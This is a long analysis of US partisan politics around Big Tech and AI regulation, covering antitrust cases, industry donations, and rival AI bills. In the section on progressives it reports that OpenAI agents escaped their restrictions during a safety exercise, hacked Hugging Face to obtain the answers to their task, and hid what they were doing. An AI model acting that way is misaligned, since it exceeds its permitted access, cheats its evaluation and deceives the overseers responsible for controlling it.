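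Haugen's main point was that outsiders could not check either account. In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she compared Facebook's regulators to a transport department that could watch cars drive past but never crash-test one. Scientists could test cigarettes and show that filters did not make them safer, but nobody outside Facebook could test its feed. She wrote that while the company operated "in the dark", it was "accountable to no one". She wanted Congress to give independent researchers full access to Facebook's data, and thought changes to Section 230 would not be enough.

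### The argument from attention, data and market power

Progressives trace these failures to a single business model. Facebook and Google charge users nothing and sell advertisers access to them, so revenue grows with the time people spend on the service and with how precisely ads are targeted. A company therefore has a reason to rank posts by how strongly people react, since that keeps them on the service. It also has a reason to collect as much personal data as possible and to be vague about doing so. When a teenager becomes distressed or a foreign agency exploits the feed, the company suffers little of the harm.

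Customers who dislike a product can usually leave, which gives the seller a reason to treat them well. Leaving Facebook is harder because a social network is useful only if a person's friends are on it, which economists call a network effect. Users also had fewer alternatives after Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014.

The fullest version of this argument came from Democratic staff of a House subcommittee under David Cicilline of Rhode Island, who spent 16 months investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google and gathered nearly 1.3 million documents. The House Judiciary Committee's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020) quotes a 2012 message in which Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook "can likely always just buy any competitive startups". By 2018 the company saw more competition among its own apps than from any other firm. Regulators had examined only one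 of its nearly 100 acquisitions in depth, the purchase of Instagram, and had let it proceed. The staff treated a loss of privacy on a free service as equivalent to a price rise, and concluded that Facebook's quality had declined without competition, with weaker privacy and much more misinformation.

Amazon and Google fitted the argument differently, as gatekeepers that other businesses could not avoid. Amazon had 2.3 million active outside sellers, about 37% of whom had no other source of income, and it competed with them while setting the marketplace's rules. Google was the default search engine on most of the world's devices and placed its own services above rivals'. The staff recommended that Congress separate some of the companies' businesses, stop them favouring their own products and make large mergers harder. Lina Khan, a lawyer on the investigation, later led the FTC under President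 Biden.

The main published rebuttal, *Seventeen Flaws in the Cicilline Antitrust Report on Competition in Digital Markets* (2020), came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology firms. The paper accuses the staff of favouring small firms over consumers, mistaking long-term investment for an attempt to destroy rivals, and assuming that no newcomer will displace today's leaders.

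TikTok poses a harder problem for the progressive argument. It quickly took users from Facebook and Instagram, which suggests that the market was not closed, and its feed depended even more on predicting what would hold a person's attention. Meta then copied the feed. Competition may therefore protect privacy, or protect small sellers from high fees, without making feeds any less compulsive. Rules on product design would probably do more to address compulsive feeds than a breakup would.

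### The federal cases against Google, Meta and Amazon

Having a monopoly is not in itself illegal in the United States. To win a monopoly case, the government must define a market, show that a company dominates it, and show that the company gained or kept its position by shutting out rivals rather than by offering something better. The table shows where the four main cases stood in early December 2026.

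| Company and market | Who sued, and when | Trial court's ruling | Current position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, online search | Justice Department, October 2020 | Illegal monopoly (August 2024); no breakup (September 2025) | Both sides are appealing |
| Meta, social networking | FTC, December 2020 | No monopoly (November 2025) | The FTC is appealing |
| Google, advertising technology | Justice Department, January 2023 | Illegal monopoly (April 2025); no breakup (September 2026) | Google must change how it runs its ad exchange |
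| Amazon, online retail | FTC, September 2023 | None yet | Trial starts on 29 March 2027 |

Courts ruled that Google broke the law in both of its cases, but did not break up the company in either. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had paid Apple and others billions of dollars a year to make it their default search engine. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search, and he let the payments continue in a less restrictive form. Enforcers have asked an appeals court to end the payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The parties wanted a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

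The second case concerned AdX, Google's exchange for selling advertising space on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema had found that Google illegally tied AdX to the software publishers use to sell their space (Washington Examiner, *Judge allows Google to avoid breakup in win against DOJ*). But on 2 September 2026 she rejected every structural remedy the government proposed, including the sale of AdX (PPC Land, 2026).

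Meta won outright because of how Judge James Boasberg defined the market. The FTC had counted only services for keeping up with friends and family. Boasberg found that Meta competes with YouTube and TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026), and by the time of the trial friends' posts took up only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. He also required proof that Meta was a monopoly in 2025, years after the purchases. Critics say this rewards delay, since a company can buy its rivals, grow for a decade and then point to whatever competitors have since appeared. The appeal was still open in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

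The FTC and 17 states accuse Amazon of fighting sellers' efforts to offer lower prices elsewhere, according to Reuters' *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon*. A judge let most of the case go ahead in 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and the trial has since been moved from October 2026 to March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*. The Justice Department also has a case pending against Apple. The government has failed in all three of its attempts so far to break up a large technology company, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* notes. Courts have confirmed that Google broke the law, a substantial part of the progressive case, but have not accepted breakups as the remedy.

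Trump's first administration brought the two earliest cases and Biden's brought the rest. Godoy (2026), in *FTC appeals ruling in Meta antitrust case over Instagram, WhatsApp deals*, describes the Meta suit as part of a crackdown that Trump began. His second administration has continued all of the cases, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that the industry now controls it. Some progressives still suspect its motives. The American Economic Liberties Project's *FTC Appeal in Meta Case Should Serve to Uphold Antitrust Law* (2026) supported the appeal, but hoped that it was not an attempt "to extort concessions from Meta on behalf of a corrupt administration".

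### Musk, the inauguration and Meta's fact-checkers

Musk changed how Democrats thought about ownership of social media. After buying Twitter for $44 billion, he dismissed most of its staff, restored Trump's account and used his own, the most-followed on the site, to campaign for Trump. To Democrats, this proved that one man could buy a forum for public debate and use it to help his party. He also spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars on the 2024 election, mostly through America PAC, a super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Earlier that year, however, regulators had allowed them to coordinate door-to-door canvassing with campaigns, and America PAC took over much of Trump's canvassing in the states that decided the result.

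Trump then gave Elon Musk a role in government. The Department of Government Efficiency, a White House office despite its name, sent small teams into federal agencies to cancel contracts, cut staff and examine payment systems. Musk led the effort in practice without Senate confirmation, while his companies held billions of dollars in federal contracts and answered to several of the agencies involved. In February 2025, he celebrated the near-closure of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees payment apps, days after X had announced a payment service. The White House said he would step aside from any conflict of interest, but left him to decide when he had one.

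Other executives were more cautious and gave much less. Trump's committee raised a record $239 million for his January 2025 inauguration, including at least $1 million each from Amazon and Meta and $1 million from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025). Barack Obama's two inaugurations and Joe Biden's one raised a combined $157 million, although both men limited the size of gifts, as the Bloomberg reporter Allison points out. The law sets no limit, according to the television station KVIA, which also reported that Zuckerberg and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos had prime seats at the swearing-in. The committee's disclosures may understate the gifts, since NOTUS's *Major Corporations Reported Bigger Donations to Trump’s Inauguration Than His Committee Disclosed* found that Amazon and Microsoft had reported larger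 sums to Congress.

A million dollars is trivial for any of these companies, and many Democrats cared more about what the companies changed, such as Meta's decision shortly before the inauguration to end its American fact-checking programme. Under the programme, outside organisations chose which claims to check and rated their accuracy. Meta itself then showed false posts to fewer people, as PolitiFact, one of the partners, explained. Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, in which users write corrections and rate one another's. Associated Press' *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025) compares the system to the one on Musk's platform. Notes add information but do not reduce a post's reach.

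Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison, as Fortune (2024) recalled when Meta made its inaugural donation. When a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to those threats by ending fact checking, Trump answered, "Probably," according to OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025). Conservatives welcomed the decision as an overdue correction, but it resembles one they condemn from 2021, when Facebook removed more posts about COVID-19 after criticism from the Biden White House. Both times, the company changed its rules to suit the party in power or about to take power, and Zuckerberg described the decision as his own.

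Biden gave the complaint its best-known phrase in his farewell address on 15 January 2025. He said that an oligarchy was taking shape in America and warned of "the potential rise of a tech-industrial complex", the Associated Press reported. The phrase adapts Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 warning that the armed forces and their suppliers might gain undue influence over policy. GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2025) connected the speech to the influence of Musk and other billionaires.

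Many Democrats describe this as capture, meaning that an industry controls the officials who should restrain it. They argue that monopoly profits paid for the influence and that the influence now protects the profits. But much of the evidence also fits the opposite account, in which the president dominates the companies. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and quarrelled with Trump within days, and Trump threatened to cancel his contracts. Google, Meta and Amazon are still fighting his administration in court. A plausible middle view is that the president uses both favours and threats, so a company gains from being close to him and suffers for keeping its distance. That is still a serious problem for the public, because a company's standing then depends on its loyalty rather than on the law.

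### The firms' earlier closeness to Democrats

Defenders of the companies reply that large firms court every administration, and that Democrats objected only when they lost the industry's favour. They can cite plenty of evidence from the Obama years. White House visitor logs show that Google's representatives averaged more than one meeting there a week from 2009 to late 2015. Eric Schmidt, Google's chairman, advised Obama's campaigns. In January 2013 the FTC closed an investigation of Google's search business without suing, although some of its staff had recommended a lawsuit. Obama's press secretary, Jay Carney, also went to Amazon, and his campaign manager, David Plouffe, went to Uber and later to Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation.

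Obama's 2012 campaign used the Facebook feature that Cambridge Analytica later exploited. Supporters who installed the campaign's app gave it access to their lists of friends, and the campaign suggested which friends they should persuade to vote. Carol Davidsen, who worked on the campaign's data, wrote in 2018 that Facebook had let the campaign do things it would not have let others do "because they were on our side". Facebook denied any special treatment. The supporters knew they were helping a campaign, while the people who took the personality quiz did not, but the friends had not agreed in either case.

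The pattern continued under Biden. Employees of the large technology firms gave overwhelmingly to Democrats in 2020, and Microsoft gave $500,000 to Biden's inauguration, as it had to Trump's first. Also in 2020, Zuckerberg and his wife gave hundreds of millions of dollars to help local offices run the election, which many Republicans saw as help for Democratic cities. Altman donated to Democrats before he gave to Trump.

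This history undermines any claim that the industry has changed its political principles, since the companies seem to have had few. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about power, because a firm that can win favours from both parties is harder to regulate than one with a single ally. Some progressives also objected before 2024, as Cicilline's investigation and the Biden administration's lawsuits show. And Musk went further than any executive of the Obama years by financing a campaign and then directing cuts to the government that regulated his companies.

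### The inference for AI

Progressives expect the same sequence with AI, with more at stake. Google, Microsoft and Amazon own much of the computing power that AI models need, and OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known newer companies, grew with their money and servers. If AI can do the work of employees, income that now goes to wages will go to whoever owns the systems, and workers will lose the bargaining power that comes from being hard to replace. The owners will then have more money to spend on politics. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* quotes Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, arguing that the public must not leave AI's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". His bill with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of the House, would give the public half of the largest AI companies and halt the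 construction of data centres.

Progressives distrust voluntary promises because Facebook broke its privacy commitments for years while under a government order. They saw little reason to rely on an AI developer's unenforceable pledge to test its own models. *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, from Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, cites a 2023 poll in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. The AI Policy Institute, which wants stricter rules, helped to run that poll. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit models for security review but does not require it. Biden also began with voluntary commitments, which seven companies made in July 2023, before he imposed some reporting requirements that October.

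In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, also in Public Citizen's collection, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. That expectation makes the progressive account persuasive to voters who have never followed an antitrust case, though it isn't evidence of what has happened to employment. *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) cites a survey of competitive districts in which 65% of voters agreed that AI executives belong to "a corrupt elite" that profits from harmful, addictive products. The pollsters supplied that loaded wording, so the result is better evidence that voters will accept the description than that they would choose it themselves.

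The comparison with social media is weakest on market structure. OpenAI was a small laboratory when it released ChatGPT and overtook Google, and judges have treated AI as a source of new competition. Some rules that progressives want could reduce that competition if only the largest companies could afford to comply. Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models, and critics on both the left and the right suspected him of trying to keep smaller rivals out.

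## Divisions inside each party

Neither party's complaint about the technology industry has led it to a single position on AI. Among Republicans, the technology right (investors and executives who joined or backed the Trump coalition) wants light regulation, while populists such as Senator Josh Hawley want to curb the large companies. Among Democrats, progressives also want to curb the large companies, while moderates want safety rules that leave room for the industry to grow. Many politicians fit none of these groups neatly, and in 2026 some changed their minds as the models became more capable.

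### The technology right

Marc Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely popular web browser, and now runs the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz. He had supported several Democrats for president, most recently Hillary Clinton in 2016. In July 2024 he and Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda*, and within two weeks they announced they were backing Trump.

"Little Tech" is their name for start-ups. They argued that American economic and military power depends on new companies, and that bad government policy had become "the #1 threat" to them. They said regulators had used investigations and threats to cripple cryptocurrency firms and were beginning to treat AI firms the same way. They also said officials were stopping large companies from buying small ones, which is how many founders and investors make their money. The two men thought Biden's proposed tax on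 unrealised gains would destroy start-ups. Under his plan, people worth more than $100 million would have owed tax on shares that had risen in value, even if they had sold none and had no cash to pay with.

Some Democrats accept part of this account. A House Democrat whose district includes about half of Silicon Valley told Axios (2025) that people there complained of "excessive regulation" and of politicians who would not learn about a technology before regulating it. In *Ctrl-Alt-Delete*, a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, Horwitz and Freed (2025) wrote that Democrats had gone from embracing innovation under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama to something close to "downright hostility". According to The Bulwark's *Dems to America*, the Biden administration's antitrust cases and its warnings about social media and AI help explain the industry's move towards Trump.

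Founders clearly felt unwelcome, but that does not show that regulation was the main reason they left. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) says so many technology leaders switched parties because Trump had promised the industry a free hand. Andreessen's own interests are also mixed. He joined Facebook's board in 2008, and his firm invested in Instagram before Facebook bought it. An investor who hopes to sell companies to Facebook loses when regulators block mergers, whereas a founder trying to compete with Facebook may gain.

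The technology right's case against AI rules begins with the cost of compliance. Testing a model, documenting the results and dealing with an agency may cost a company of fifty people nearly as much as a company of fifty thousand, so a rule that Google can easily afford to follow could put a start-up out of business. The largest firms may therefore welcome regulation. How well this argument applies to a law depends on which companies the law covers. Requiring a licence for every model would hit small firms hardest, but a law covering only companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training would exempt nearly all small firms.

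David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former adviser on AI, has made this argument against the leading laboratories. In October 2025, while still in government, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories called for slower development. According to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), Sacks replied that if OpenAI and Anthropic really thought progress was too fast, they could slow down without asking Washington to hold back their competitors. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made the same point and rejected an emergency moratorium.

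Sacks found a real weakness in the laboratories' position, since nobody forces a company to train its next model quickly. Bernie Sanders has attacked the same weakness from the left. In a September 2026 statement from his Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all promised to stop if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and argued that none had done anything meaningful to honour the promise. The laboratories' best answer is that a company that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investors to its rivals, one of which then builds the dangerous model anyway. Only a rule that applies to every company removes that disadvantage. Sacks's challenge is a fair test of whether the executives are sincere, but one company's restraint would do little to reduce the danger.

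The other main argument is that the country with the best AI will gain a lasting military and economic advantage, so any delay at home lets Chinese laboratories catch up. Trump sums this up as "Whoever wins AI wins," and in September he told the United Nations that America was ahead of China "by a lot". The two claims are in tension, because a large lead would leave some room for caution.

Trahan (2026), a Democratic member of the House from Massachusetts, called the China argument "debunked" in a December essay, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. She noted that California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January and that many of the world's top AI companies are still there. The law was less than a year old when she wrote, and it mostly requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. Its record so far is reasonable evidence that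 disclosure rules do not drive companies away, but it shows almost nothing about what a long pause would do.

By the spring of 2026 the technology right was less dominant in Washington than its supporters had hoped. Leicht, who wants a more moderate version of its programme, judged in *Failing the Future* that the movement had "mostly held a draw in domestic politics" and that its super PACs, meant to frighten politicians, had provoked defiance instead. The movement could still count on the president. On 21 May Trump called off an order that would have set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to advanced models, because he did not want to weaken America's lead. The next month, though, he signed an order for voluntary reviews.

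### The populist right

Josh Hawley has pursued technology firms since 2017, when, as Missouri's attorney general, he opened an investigation of Google. He expects AI to repeat the harm that social media did, with many of the same companies in charge.

Josh Hawley's most concrete example of harm from AI involves children. In September 2025 he chaired a Senate hearing at which parents described how their teenagers had killed or injured themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. The following month he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors. These chatbots imitate friends or romantic partners, and their makers have the same reason as social media companies to keep people using them. The ban would also burden adults, because companies could enforce it only by checking every user's age.

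Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, also proposed that large companies report how many jobs they cut because of AI. Populist conservatives value a job for more than its wage, and believe a government cheque cannot fully replace work that supports a family and gives people a place in their community. Hawley made this a matter of principle in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He accused AI's promoters of transhumanism, the belief that technology should carry people beyond the limits of human nature, and argued that transhumanism was incompatible with the American belief in the worth of ordinary people.

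Steve Bannon, who worked in Trump's White House in 2017 and now hosts the podcast *War Room*, frames the issue as one of power. "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore," he told an audience in Washington (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). In October 2025 he had signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it.

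Other conservatives share the distrust without wanting a ban. A writer in The American Conservative, a magazine of the populist right, argued for what he called AI realism. He wrote that conservatives cannot leave the subject to anyone who cares most about a company's value, size, data or hold on the market, including members of their own coalition. He also rejected "reactionary panic", since nobody can wish the technology away.

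The hardest problem for populist conservatives is that curbing the technology companies takes a strong regulator, which many in their own party believe would end up policing speech. Hawley has accepted that risk. In 2023 he and Blumenthal proposed an independent body to license advanced AI, and in 2025 they introduced a bill that would require developers to submit the most advanced systems to the Energy Department for evaluation. The department's safety tests would leave little room for policing speech, but the licensing body would have had wide authority.

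Some Republicans who are not populists have begun to fear the most capable AI models. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate nominee in the swing state of Michigan, said in September 2026 that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had convinced him that "we must slow down development". By then Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk", the possibility that it could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Basu reports that Trump dismissed the warnings as the work of "a lot of negative forces". Republicans who want strict rules therefore have to oppose a president most of them support.

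### The progressives

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want to ban superintelligent AI and pause development of other kinds. Their main evidence is an incident that became public in July 2026. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it broke their instructions. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

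Sanders argues that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control of the technology, society should not let them make it more powerful. Casar adds that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", and that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. The incident is strong evidence that a leading laboratory could not contain or promptly detect its own agents. It supports mandatory outside oversight more directly than it supports a permanent ban, since regulators might be able to make such systems safe.

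Their bill, which they unveiled on 23 September, would do the following:

- ban the development and use of superintelligence permanently;
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules;
- require companies to submit plans before they develop an advanced system and to get approval before they release it;
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
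- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, supported by export controls.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also counts any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word normally refers to something beyond artificial general intelligence, the term for AI that equals human reasoning, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains. The bill sets a much lower bar by including systems that only match people. On the day Sanders announced it, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence.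 On a broad reading, the permanent ban could therefore cover a product already on sale.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. He described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. The department would have to decide how much deception counts, because models can already deceive people in some tests.

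Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Brendan Steinhauser, a campaigner who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the two men for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

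Not every progressive believes the danger is real. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast, and argued that the government could use laws it already has. Sacks also suspects the laboratories of acting out of self-interest, but he wants less regulation, while Wimbish and Dayen want more enforcement. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes Sanders as an exception on a left that mostly dislikes AI without engaging with it. Elizabeth Warren, a progressive senator from Massachusetts, is closer to Sanders and backed a pause on advanced AI in September (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

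Sanders's plan for public ownership deals with money and control rather than safety. In his op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that AI companies built their models, mostly without permission or payment, from books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations that millions of people produced. "When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth," he wrote. He compared the idea to the funds Norway and Alaska use to save and distribute their oil money, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves proposed public funds with stakes in AI.

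The comparison with oil is imperfect because governments often own the oil beneath their land, whereas most of what the companies trained their models on belongs to particular authors or is free for anyone to read. If the companies took authors' work unlawfully, they owe compensation to those authors rather than to the whole population. The better argument for a public stake may be that AI could move a large share of national income from workers to shareholders, and that making everyone a shareholder would spread the gains.

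Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares that would go into a public fund. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that harm the public. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate them from their AI business. Sanders's Senate office values the fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. An annual payment of 5% would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

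Those payments would need a source of cash, and young companies that spend heavily on growth seldom pay dividends. If the fund sold shares instead, it would gradually lose the votes that give the public its control. The office also claims that the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. Taxpayers would have no invested money to lose, but the public's half would lose value along with everyone else's. Ownership could also weaken safety rules, because voters who received a yearly AI dividend would have a reason to oppose anything that lowered the companies' value, including a pause.

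Trump has endorsed a version of the same idea. In June he spoke of an arrangement in which the American public "essentially becomes a partner" in AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said Trump prefers "pre-distribution", in which people own assets from the start, to giving away cash, Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports. The White House has not explained how large a stake it wants or what it would do with one. Sanders's bill had no co-sponsors when he introduced it, and he had not discussed it with the White House, Fortune (2026) reported.

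His moratorium on new data centres, which he proposed with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, shows how many issues progressives want to settle at once. According to Gizmodo, it would last until Congress passed laws that require government approval of AI systems before release, keep electricity prices from rising, protect the climate, prevent job losses and share AI's economic gains. Congress has struggled to pass even narrow AI laws, so a moratorium with those conditions could last for many years.

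### The moderate Democrats

Moderate Democrats think their party has confused regulating the industry with attacking it. The New Democrat Coalition, a group of moderate House members, calls "tech bashing" a "poll-driven electoral strategy" in its innovation agenda. The group argues that founders of smaller companies struggle with expensive cities and a shortage of skilled workers. Andreessen also speaks for start-ups but mainly blames regulators for their troubles.

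Third Way has supplied much of the moderates' case. In *The Future of Tech*, Whittaker wrote that "sitting on your hands isn't an effective way to govern" and warned against fixating on risks. Her example is privacy, where the United States still lacks a comprehensive national standard after years of discussion, though most other developed economies have one. Third Way's proposals have included letting companies build data centres on federal land, attracting foreign AI specialists and using robots for public services such as sanitation, according to Semafor's *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump’s AI agenda*. More than 80 labour, civil-rights and other groups answered Trump's AI agenda with a six-sentence statement that put people's needs before technology lobbyists but offered no specific policies. Third Way's proposals are more practical, though many would also please the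 industry.

Third Way's 2026 memo "Tech Realism" places its position between two groups. "Reckless Optimists" oppose meaningful oversight of AI, and "Reactionary Pessimists" want to ban it or pause it indefinitely, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026). Third Way's alternative combines safety guardrails, consumer protection, retraining and a stronger safety net, while letting companies continue to innovate. These labels make the middle position look better. Sanders and Casar propose a temporary pause on advanced AI, not an indefinite one, although their pause has no end date and their ban on superintelligence is permanent.

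Trahan's position shows how far some moderates have moved. In June 2026 she described her draft bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as a way to meet the threats from AI "without smothering American innovation". By December, with Democrats about to control Congress, she was calling strong safety and transparency requirements "table stakes", the minimum for joining the debate. She wants to know who is responsible when an AI agent harms someone. Her revised FRONTIER Act would let the government pause a model if its developer failed to control a catastrophic risk, whereas Sanders would stop all advanced AI development until regulators had written rules. They disagree mainly about whether the developer or the government should have to prove its case first.

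Trahan's first draft divided Democrats because it would have displaced some state AI laws for three years. Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, House Democrats who lead a party commission on AI, said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". In January, advocacy groups had accused the commission's leaders of deep ties to Big Tech, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026).

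Some progressives fear that moderates will side with the industry again once they have power. Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, wrote after the midterms in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* (2026) that members of both parties had a long habit of caving in to technology firms, and that the firms were already courting Democrats again. Google's closeness to the Obama White House gives her warning some support. But The Bulwark spoke to party leaders and found that many Democrats now see an advantage in confronting the industry. Industry money has become a risk as well as a benefit to candidates who accept it.

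### Two alliances across party lines

These divisions make two coalitions possible, as the Center for Data Innovation argued in November 2026. One would unite progressives and populist Republicans who want to curb technology companies and slow AI down. The other would unite moderates in both parties who want safeguards but also faster adoption. The centre, an offshoot of the industry-funded Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, favours the moderates, but its description of the choice is still useful.

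| | Critics of the industry | Moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent members | Sanders, Casar, Bannon, Hawley | Trahan, Gottheimer, Obernolte, Mike Lawler |
| What they agree on | The companies have too much power; advanced AI needs much stricter safeguards; data centres need limits | AI should keep advancing; developers should follow safety standards; government should support testing |
| Where they part | How to deal with China; how broad the limits should be; Trump | State AI laws; voluntary or compulsory standards; how much else to regulate |

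The critics' alliance was most visible on 15 September 2026, when Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger control of AI, organised the event. Sanders said that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". Both men attacked the industry's power, and both have opposed data centres.

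They then proposed opposite policies towards China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party at once, with no access to American chips or other technology, before turning to rules at home. The two could agree on some export controls, which are also in Sanders's and Casar's bill. But a treaty needs contact, and probably inspections, since neither country would stop without checking that the other had. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". A complete break would make that much harder. The technology right argues against a pause mainly by pointing to China, so this disagreement leaves the critics without a shared answer to their strongest opponents.

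Trump is another obstacle to the alliance. Sanders used the event to call the president's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing", an attack that few Republicans in office could join. Bannon has an audience but no vote in Congress. The alliance is strongest where its members oppose something specific, such as a data centre or a chatbot that befriends children. Hawley, a populist Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, have agreed on detailed rules in their bills, but none of Sanders's proposals has drawn comparable Republican support.

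Moderates have had more success at writing bills together. On the same day in September that Sanders announced his ban, Gottheimer and Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. In the Senate, the Republican leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

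The moderates' partnerships are also fragile. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, said in June that he would look to the committee in charge of the subject for an AI bill rather than to Obernolte, and the Democratic commission rejected Trahan's draft. On jobs, the Center for Data Innovation thinks Third Way is too concerned with protecting workers from disruption. The center wants to speed up adoption to move workers into more productive jobs. Moderates agree more easily on data centres. Democratic governors such as Maura Healey of Massachusetts and Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan have resisted blanket opposition to them, and some Republicans have become interested in who pays for the electricity.

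The coalitions partly overlap. Trahan now supports powers that would have sounded radical in 2024, Hawley wants the government to evaluate models, and Casar believes that advocates of serious rules are "closer than ever to breaking the dam". Tests for catastrophic risk are the most plausible common ground, because they don't require a settlement with China or a judgement about political speech.

### What the groups dispute

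Much of the disagreement is about what happened over the past decade. Populist conservatives remember censorship, progressives remember monopolies and broken promises, and the technology right remembers hostile officials. Moderates are more likely to think their own party overreacted. Conservatives have reason to fear giving a new agency power over AI if officials used the platforms to silence people. If the companies ignored harm until someone forced them to act, voluntary commitments look inadequate. Both could be true, which would make it harder to design a good law.

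The groups also disagree about whether AI systems are politically biased, and in whose favour. Many conservatives, populist or not, think chatbots lean left. Progressives are more likely to worry that an owner such as Elon Musk will adjust a chatbot to match his own politics. Either belief can justify government action, but conservatives would want protection from bias introduced in training, while progressives would want protection from interference by owners.

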